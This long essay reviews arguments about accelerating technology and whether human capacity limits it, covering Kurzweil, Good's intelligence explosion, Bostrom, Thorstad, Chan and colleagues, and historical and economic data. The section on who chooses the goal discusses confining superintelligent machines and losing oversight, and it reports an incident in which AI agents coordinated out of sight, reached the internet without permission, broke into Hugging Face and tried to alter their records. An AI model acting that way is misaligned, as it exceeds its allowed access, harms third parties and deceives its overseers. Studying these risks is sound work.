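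If each item calls on ten items at the level below, one statement directs 1,000 items three levels down. With another layer on top, one statement directs 10,000, with no more effort from the programmer. Engelbart described these levels to explain where a computer's apparent intelligence comes from, but they also suggest how people of fixed ability could direct an exponentially growing amount of machine work. Brooks's estimate that high-level languages raised productivity at least fivefold is some evidence that adding layers works.

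The statement can be short because other people have already made the choices at the lower levels. A programmer who asks for a sorted list usually doesn't care how the machine sorts it. These layers help less when the person asking cares about the details, or when nobody has decided them yet.

Even exponential growth in human capacity may be too slow. Suppose people can direct all technical output at first, but output doubles every two years and the amount people can direct doubles every three. After twelve years, output has grown 64-fold and human capacity only 16-fold, so people can direct only a quarter of the output. Engelbart gave no rate, and the layers argument alone does not imply one.

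### Merging with machines

Kurzweil did not think better tools would be enough. He wrote that progress must clearly reach a point where "unenhanced humans", meaning people as they are now, cannot think fast enough to keep up. He also wrote that progress would get out of their control, and that the idea of having a hand "on the plug" was an illusion.

His solution was to change people. He expected that by about 2030 "nanobots", robots no larger than blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with neurons and add to its hundred trillion connections. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created.

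Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expects $1,000 to buy 2 × 10²⁶ a second by about 2049. If someone merged with a $1,000 computer that year, their biological brain would do about one ten-billionth of the combined calculations. The brain might still be in control, just as a driver controls a car while supplying hardly any of the power that moves it. But a driver can see where the car is going and brake in time. If the biological brain still took seconds to reach a decision, it would react too late, like Wiener's driver in front of the wall.

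Kurzweil would reply that the machine part is human too, because it derives from human civilisation. On that definition, people keep up whatever happens, so no observation could count against the claim that they do. For people who refuse enhancement, he expects machines to act as "transcendent servants" that spend a trivial part of their capacity on human wishes. He is predicting that the machines will be kind, which gives people no way to correct them if they are not.

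Kurzweil thought people could keep some control, though not by abandoning whole fields of technology, which competition would make "economic suicide". He preferred narrow prohibitions. For example, engineers might agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or might require each device to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He cited computer viruses as a precedent, and estimated their damage at a small fraction of the benefit of computer networks. He acknowledged that these viruses do not kill people, but thought society would respond more seriously to something that did.

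### Whether growth has to level off

The forecaster Theodore Modis and others object that growth in nature is logistic, so a steep curve is a sign that growth will level off. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, a book appendix, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles many times in an instant and then stops because it has used up its fuel or blown it apart.

Kurzweil agrees that growth in a single technology ends, just as rabbits in Australia multiply until they run out of food. But he argues that technology as a whole draws on two almost unlimited resources, its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, and that limits on matter and energy will not constrain it this century.

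However, a succession of S-curves does not have to add up to an exponential. The table shows three ways the ceilings of five successive technologies might rise if each reaches its ceiling ten years after the last.

| Technology | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ceiling is ten times the last | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Each ceiling is ten units higher | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
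| Each rise is half the one before | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

A new technology takes over on schedule in every row, but only the first row grows exponentially, and the last levels off at 20. Kurzweil therefore has to show both that new technologies keep arriving and that each brings as large a proportional gain as the one before. His chart supports this for computing up to 2000.

*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* also tries to show that the law leads to absurdity. Kurzweil expected one block of 20 years' progress to take 14 years from 2000, and the next to take seven. If the time keeps halving, the fifteenth block takes about eight hours and arrives before 2030. But this halving is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil's assumption does not require. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes about eleven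 months. He also said that the acceleration was itself increasing, which would shorten these times, but he insisted that growth would remain finite.

### Extrapolation and the choice of milestones

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected that extending a trend does not explain it. He pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Such a trend is no reason to expect a similar one in medicine or brain science. Kurzweil had a fair reply for computing, where the improvement began decades before anyone made a chip, but that reply does not extend to fields without such a record.

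Nordmann's example was a device for sending signals from the brain to a computer. It sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. A straight line through those two figures gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 21 letters, while constant percentage growth gives about 1.4 million bits. We can't tell from the two figures which projection is right. According to Nordmann, the real limit was the intense concentration users needed to send each bit, and removing that limit would take a much better understanding of the brain.

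Kurzweil argues that change accelerates because people use tools to make better tools. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein was startled by the idea that the pace of change does not depend on any particular technology. He thought this idea would change how people must think about technology if someone could formalise it. Kurzweil's equations formalise it only for computing.

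Outside computing, the case relies heavily on lists of great events. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Kurzweil seems to have picked examples that fit and left out the many technologies that do not. A list can appear to show acceleration even if nothing has accelerated. If someone picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000, the gaps between them shrink from 9,000 years to 900 to 90, whatever the events were. People who remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones may produce such a list without meaning to.

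The same problem affects Nordmann's evidence that progress has slowed. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and he thought his own lifetime had brought much less change. One reader replied with a list of dozens of changes since about 1957, including pacemakers and container shipping. The computing chart is better evidence than either set of examples because it puts every machine on one scale, although Kurzweil also chose which 49 machines to include.

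### What would count against the law

A test of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns needs a measure and a deadline fixed in advance, because otherwise a defender of the law can treat any slowdown as a pause between two S-curves. In Kurzweil's figures, the doubling time for computing power per dollar got shorter from each period to the next. If it went back up to three years and stayed there for a decade, the law would have failed in the field that supports it best. He also made dated predictions, including that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023 and that one cent would buy the same by about 2037.

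Kurzweil made a stricter prediction for the economy, that its underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from 3.5 per cent a year in 2000, growth would have reached 7 per cent in 2010 and 14 per cent in 2020. Rich economies have grown far more slowly. His argument about the software of intelligence is harder to test. AI Impacts notes that he expects the software to develop quickly but does not measure that speed in years, and that settling his disagreement with Allen would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

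To test Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns for technology in general, researchers could ask people who do not know the hypothesis to choose a broad set of technologies beforehand. It would be evidence against the law if most of those technologies took longer and longer to double in performance. Whether people keep up has to be measured separately, for example by the share of new technical work that they understand well enough to correct. If that share fell while performance accelerated, Kurzweil would be right about technology but wrong about people keeping up with it.

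## The case that machines will take over the design

Kurzweil wanted people to keep a role in design by merging with machines, but the statistician I. J. Good thought that machines could do the designing without them. Good accepted that human designers are slow and concluded that machines would replace them. His argument is therefore the most direct answer to the claim that human capacity limits technological change.

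### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His best-known version, Good (1966), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs as follows:

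1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Once a machine designs better than any person, human designers drop out, because nobody gains by giving them the work. The great designers Brooks wanted firms to train, and the increasingly specialised inventors in Benjamin Jones's model, would no longer limit the pace of design. In terms of Amdahl's law, machines could speed up all of the design work.

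Good's definition covers more than design. Writing a specification and checking a result are also intellectual activities, so his machine would do them better than people too. Two of the limits that other writers proposed would remain. Experiments would still take time, and a client would still have to say whether a product was what he wanted.

The argument is weakest in the step from one better machine to a long series of them. A machine that surpasses its designers can presumably repeat what they did and build its own equal. But it might not be able to build something much better, and even if it could, its successor might not. Good (1962) raised another difficulty, that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better design. He suggested letting such a machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

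### How much better each generation must be

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument more formally. He used "AI" for machines as intelligent as people, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than people, and "AI++" for machines of far greater intelligence. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing prevents it. Writing about a talk by Chalmers for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. In a reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers (2012) claimed that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific defeating conditions hold.

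The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 73 generations the machines are a thousand times more intelligent than the first. But if each gain is only half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

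Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was small, he argued, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains will stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also pointed out that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Intelligence and the ability to design machines may therefore not rise together.

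### Design effort and difficulty

Two later writers treated the size of the gains as an open question. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in 2013 what return a machine would get from investing its intelligence in improving itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same question as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. Bostrom assumed that a machine twice as intelligent contributes twice as much design effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. For faster growth, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence halves the effort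 needed to gain the next unit. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the eighteenth month, and then becomes infinite.

An equation reproduces these figures. Suppose people supply one unit of effort throughout and the machine supplies I units, where I is its intelligence and starts at 1. Intelligence then grows at the rate k(1 + I)I, with k set so that people working alone would double it every 18 months. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate is k(1 + I). If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate is k(1 + I)/I. All three rates are equal at the start.

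| Months | Improvement gets easier | Difficulty stays the same | Improvement gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 25 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 18 | no finite value | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 36 | undefined | 7.0 | 3.1 |

People supply half the design effort at the start, and their share shrinks in every column. If improvement gets easier, their share falls to 21 per cent after twelve months and 4 per cent after seventeen. Even if improvement gets harder, their share falls to 32 per cent after eighteen months and 24 per cent after thirty-six. Machines can therefore take over most of the design work without any explosion. If growth is slow, human designers are not necessarily the cause.

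### Thorstad's objections

Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on Moore's law. He supposed that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort people put into designing them stayed roughly constant. If constant effort produces constant percentage growth, each extra unit of capacity must take less effort to add than the last.

Thorstad disputes both parts of this argument. The research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so it was far from constant. Capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

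The rise in research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose eighteenfold, or only about four doublings. The effort behind each additional transistor therefore fell enormously. If machines had done the research, and their design ability had grown in step with the number of transistors, they would have supplied far more effort than the work required, and growth in Bostrom's model would still have been hyperbolic.

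The point about intelligence is more serious. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If design ability behaves the same way, constant effort would add the same amount of ability each year. Since effort rose, each unit of ability must have become harder to gain, as in the last column of the table.

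Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can answer that a linear gain on one scale may be exponential on another. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But neither scale measures the ability to design machines, and this part of the dispute will be hard to settle until there is a scale that does.

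Thorstad also argues, more generally, that the hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence because it predicts such unusual growth, and that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Machines would avoid one cause of this decline, the burden of learning a large body of knowledge, but Thorstad thinks the main cause is the difficulty of the problems themselves, which would affect any researcher.

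He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow the process. Energy, cost and the size of atoms have already made it hard to shrink transistors further. He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. A 1960 model that did so implied an infinite world population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

These objections put the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion. They do not show that one is impossible, and Thorstad does not claim that they do. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. His case is therefore compatible with machines doing nearly all design work at a moderate pace.

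### From intelligence to a research workforce

A recent version of the argument avoids some of these difficulties by considering how much research machines can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes academics as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

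As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chip design tools have long helped engineers build better chips, but people still did much of the work. In the AI research loop, machines replace people in more and more of the tasks, so each improvement in the machines speeds up a larger part of the process.

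Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support AI systems equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the small units of text that AI models read and write. In one set of tests, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing daily output by tokens per task gives 20 million. The number of tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate runs from 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost no more to run than present systems.

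This approach answers part of Thorstad's objection about intelligence. If engineers halve the computing power a system needs, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same machines. This doubles the research labour without making any copy more intelligent. But doubling the labour may not double progress. The copies may duplicate each other's work, and even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

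The loop runs fastest through software, meaning the methods, data and code used to make and run AI systems. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. If a new model takes three months and a new generation of chips takes three years, the software loop completes twelve cycles for each hardware cycle. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion that software could produce without new hardware.

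They name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. Their model, unlike Bostrom's, allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh that difficulty. Researchers can test this condition with data. Even an explosion in AI abilities might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, since experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation would still take time.

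### What failure would look like

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, made Good's argument famous. Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence to speed up progress, including progress towards still more intelligent machines. If Good's argument was wrong and such machines never arrived, Vinge predicted "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thus accepted something close to the bound claim for a world in which people have to use everything themselves.

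Vinge expected that, if he was wrong about the machines, improvement in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work it required. In comments from 2003, included in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he gave a stronger argument against his view. People might build powerful enough hardware but be unable to organise it, because large software projects had become too complex. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of power adds the same fixed amount of effectiveness. Thorstad later made a similar argument about intelligence.

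Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, added that software might be too weak to support radical hardware research. He expanded on this in Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, which describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which software engineers still have to write software and attempts to fully automate large systems fail spectacularly. Customers stop wanting faster hardware because nobody can use it properly, so manufacturers slow their work on new chips even though no physical barrier stops them.

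Most of these signs are absent in 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies are also investing a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so demand for hardware has not disappeared. Transistors have become harder to shrink, but for the physical and financial reasons Thorstad gives. This is good evidence against the failure Vinge described but weaker evidence for an explosion, because a system that can write most of a company's code may still be unable to find the ideas that make its successor better.

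Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still considered that range reasonable. A little over four years of it remain. In 2007 he described the event as the creation of beings that surpass people in "every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard it has not happened, since OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

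The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a summary of a talk by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, records his objection that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. That was too early to be evidence against Vinge's forecast, but the same remark at the end of 2030 would be strong evidence against it. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and no one did. A missed date suggests that supporters of the argument have underestimated how hard the first such machine is to build, but it doesn't refute the argument about what the machine could do.

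### Who chooses the goal

Machines that do all the designing might still work towards goals that people have chosen. Good hoped they would, and wrote in 1959 that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might conflict.

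In his best-known passage, Good argues that people will need to invent nothing more after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage usually leave out this condition, according to an article on Gizmodo, along with Good's opening statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People would also have to trust the machine's advice about how to control it, so it would have to be honest before they had any independent means of control.

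Vinge argued that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of keeping it safe. Its owners could confine it, but he thought a machine that thinks a million times faster than they do would talk its way out, since it would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think in each week. They could also build rules into it, but he expected strict rules to make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without them.

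Both arguments require more than machines that can design. The first depends on machines being much faster than people, a problem Wiener had already identified when machines were slower. The second depends on what companies and governments choose to do when safety is costly. Vinge thought people could influence how the process starts. In 2003 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" over decades, which would leave time for planning and experiment. He also hoped that tools to amplify human intelligence might let researchers keep up. Muehlhauser (2012) similarly distinguishes an uncontrolled explosion, which could destroy everything people value, from a controlled one, which could benefit them enormously.

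Chan and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems, and they lose the expertise to fix them. A system with harmful aims might then corrupt the development of its successors. An incident in July 2026 showed, on a smaller scale, that people can choose a task and still lose control of how AI systems do it. OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

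The goals that people choose at the start also have to survive every later redesign. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the previous one's goals, and nobody corrects the failures, the original goals have about a 48 per cent chance of lasting through the 73 generations in the earlier example. People could prevent most of this drift by inspecting every generation before it designed the next, but they would have to work as fast as the machines or make the machines wait.

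## Whether the historical record shows acceleration

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each technological advance speeds up later ones, so past progress should have become faster and faster. If human capacity sets the pace instead, progress should have sped up only as far as people added researchers, training and better tools. Researchers have tested these predictions on several kinds of historical data, with conflicting results.

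Much of the disagreement over whether technological change has accelerated comes from researchers measuring different things. Performance is what a device does for its price, such as calculations per second per dollar. Research productivity is how much improvement a fixed amount of research produces. Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of everything people produce. Chips can improve at a steady rate while each improvement takes more engineers and the economy grows slowly.

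### Inventions per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, found that innovation per person had declined rather than accelerated. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's number by the world's population. The rate rose until the nineteenth century and then fell, and the bell-shaped curve he fitted to it peaks in 1873. His other measure, US patents per head of the US population, peaked in 1916 and had partly recovered by the 1990s. Huebner argued that if technology had no limit, each generation would have more to build on and the average person would become ever more inventive.

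He also estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A bell curve has to fall back towards zero, so anyone who fits one to the data will find a limit.

Dividing by population affects the result too, because the world's population grew 3.77-fold in the twentieth century. Huebner's formula gives about 15.7 events per billion people in 1900 and 5.9 in 2000. Multiplying the rate by population gives about 26 events in 1900, 41 around 1980 and 36 in 2000. Even a constant number of events can produce exponential progress. If each event improves a technology's performance by 10 per cent, ten events a year multiply that performance by about 2.6 every year.

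*Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports two objections to Huebner's work from John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation. The first is that more recent data showed patents per head back at 95 per cent of their peak. This objection is weakened by Smart's comments quoted in the forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), which show that he used different Patent Office tables from Huebner, so the two men may not have counted the same patents. The second is that a list of major inventions misses progress inside existing products, such as the change in car technology between the Model T and the Toyota Prius.

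Huebner thought his method understated the decline, because more of the recent events than the earlier ones were mere improvements. For example, his source lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. Patents do not show the same shift. According to Vice's *Fundamental Innovation Peaked in 1870 and That's a Good Thing*, Youn and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of new patents refine older ones, and that this share has hardly changed since about 1870.

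Other historians' lists resemble Huebner's. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 comparison in which Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and numbers from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The decline is therefore unlikely to reflect only one compiler's choices, but it could still reflect a bias that compilers share, such as a tendency to count the first aeroplane as an event but not fifty years of engine improvements.

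The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis took a middle position. In *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), he describes Huebner's claim as being about the share of the world's people who produce innovations, which can fall while innovation continues. Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a magazine's repost of a New Scientist report, gives Modis's view that the rate of change was then at its peak and would decline slowly.

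Huebner's second explanation, which is close to the bound claim, is that people may have reached the limits of the human brain because they now receive far more information than they can process. If so, he thought, artificial intelligence or tools that filter information might raise the rate of innovation again. His data cannot distinguish this explanation from an economic limit, since both predict the same falling curve.

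### What devices cost

*A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) quotes Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, who suggested the more direct method of tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation. He said some of these had grown exponentially and others had not.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting cost, using the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, many of them chemicals. For each technology, the researchers fitted the formulas to data from before a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well.

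The two laws were hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by 20 per cent, and cumulative production doubles every five years. The cost then falls by 20 per cent every five years, and an observer cannot tell whether time or production is responsible.

That ambiguity matters for the bound claim. If Wright's law describes the cause, devices improve because people make and buy more of them, so slow adoption would also slow improvement. If improvement simply comes with time, it would continue regardless of what users did.

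The study supports steady exponential improvement in many industries. Kurzweil makes a stronger claim about computing, that the percentage rate of improvement also rises. The study's sample probably overstates how fast technologies typically improve, because people keep long records of costs and output mainly for products that succeed. A product that stopped improving and disappeared is less likely to have left such records.

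### More researchers for the same progress

A smooth performance curve does not show how much work the improvement took. Wilson (2003), in *Are We Running out of New Ideas?*, found that real US spending on research and development per head grew by 3.7 per cent a year from 1953 to 2000, while patents granted to US inventors per head grew by only 1.7 per cent. At those rates, patents per research dollar fell by about 60 per cent. Wilson considered whether the law, firms' willingness to patent or the quality of patents had changed, any of which could affect the ratio without new ideas becoming scarcer.

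Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb avoided patents in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and calculated research productivity from the other two terms. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a nearly constant rate, doubling about every two years, or 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose over the same period by the factor of 18 that Thorstad cites. The table spreads that rise evenly over the years.

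| Year | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Growth in transistors (% a year) | Growth per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 1981 | 2.0 | 35 | 17.9 |
| 1991 | 3.8 | 35 | 9.1 |
| 2001 | 7.5 | 35 | 4.7 |
| 2014 | 18 | 35 | 1.9 |

On these figures, each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If firms had kept the number of researchers fixed, progress would have continued but slowed, with each doubling taking 14 per cent longer than the one before and the first ten taking about 39 years instead of 20.

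Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern beyond chips, with research effort rising and research productivity falling in crop yields, in medicine and across firms. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. *Some Facts of High-Tech Patenting* reports a related decline in patents per inventor, which was almost continuous in every technological field apart from large increases in software and semiconductors in the late 1990s.

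The measured fall in research productivity depends on the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentage gains, but research productivity rose if progress is measured in transistors added, as the dispute between Thorstad and Bostrom showed. Economists naturally use percentages because they measure economic growth that way, but engineering doesn't require them.

This is the best historical evidence for the bound claim. Moore's law depended on a research workforce that doubled about every ten years, even though it looked like a process that ran by itself. Rich countries cannot keep doubling their number of researchers forever. But the evidence does not show how much of the decline comes from Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, which machines could largely avoid. The identity also does not require the researchers to be human. If machines could do the work, their numbers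 might grow much faster than one doubling a decade.

### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations provide another way to look for a slowdown. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, rests on the idea that a disruptive work makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the works it built on. For each paper they looked at the next five years and calculated

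CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R the number that cite only the references. If six works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. It runs from −1 for a work that only consolidates earlier research to 1 for one that completely displaces it.

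Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field. Patents showed a similar fall from 1980. The average fell because researchers published far more works that were less disruptive, while the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. A steady number of breakthroughs from a growing number of researchers fits the results of Bloom and colleagues.

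*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) challenged the finding. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot count later papers as citing them, so B and R are both zero and the paper scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries are more common for older papers, often because the database is incomplete. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of the papers from an early year and 1 per cent from a late one, and every other paper scores 0.05. The average then falls from 0.145 to about 0.06, a drop of 59 per cent, even though science has not become less disruptive.

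Holst and colleagues concluded that these entries account for the decline. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding them. The original figure of more than 90 per cent is therefore unreliable, and the index adds little support for the bound claim until the two groups agree on how much of the decline is real.

### Signs of an economic singularity

If machines are about to take over from people, economic statistics might show it in advance. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in US data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). An earlier full draft (Nordhaus, 2017) sets out the tests with data up to about 2015. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

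His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and similar assets). The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, firms shift towards information capital as it gets cheaper, until nearly all production depends on an input that can itself be produced. Growth then accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and cheaper computing eventually stops affecting growth. In this model, the bound claim means that the elasticity is below 1 and will stay there.

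In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the amount of labour constant, improved capital by 10 per cent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on his chart. The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the economy accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus then checked for six signs that should appear if such a process were under way.

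| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and not clearly above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
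| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Up, although the share of computer equipment has recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity takes off in industries that use information technology | No broad rise | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss the value of digital products. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that buy them should have become unexpectedly productive, but they did not.

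Nordhaus extended past trends for the two positive signs and concluded that a singularity was at least about a century away. This extrapolation is the weakest part of his study because, in his own simulation, growth changes little for decades before it shoots up, so past trends would greatly overestimate the time left. The rise in capital's share may also have more to do with housing or faulty measurement than with computers. His data end before the language models of the 2020s, so the tests describe an economy in which machines did little research.

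The model also explains how computing could improve so fast without raising economic growth. A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. If computing makes up 5 per cent of spending and grows by 40 per cent a year, it adds two percentage points to growth. But if its price halves and people buy only 50 per cent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it, and its share of spending shrinks. In US data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, Nordhaus found a slight tendency for spending shares to fall as prices fell, which reduced overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

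Rapid progress in chips, falling research productivity and slow economic growth are compatible. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years because research effort rose fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of each doubling, and the economy grew slowly because most of what people buy still needs labour, energy and materials.

Past productivity growth may be a poor guide to full automation. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. Earlier machines mostly reduced the labor a task needed without eliminating it, so the economic record contains little evidence about full automation.

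### Kurzweil's dated forecasts

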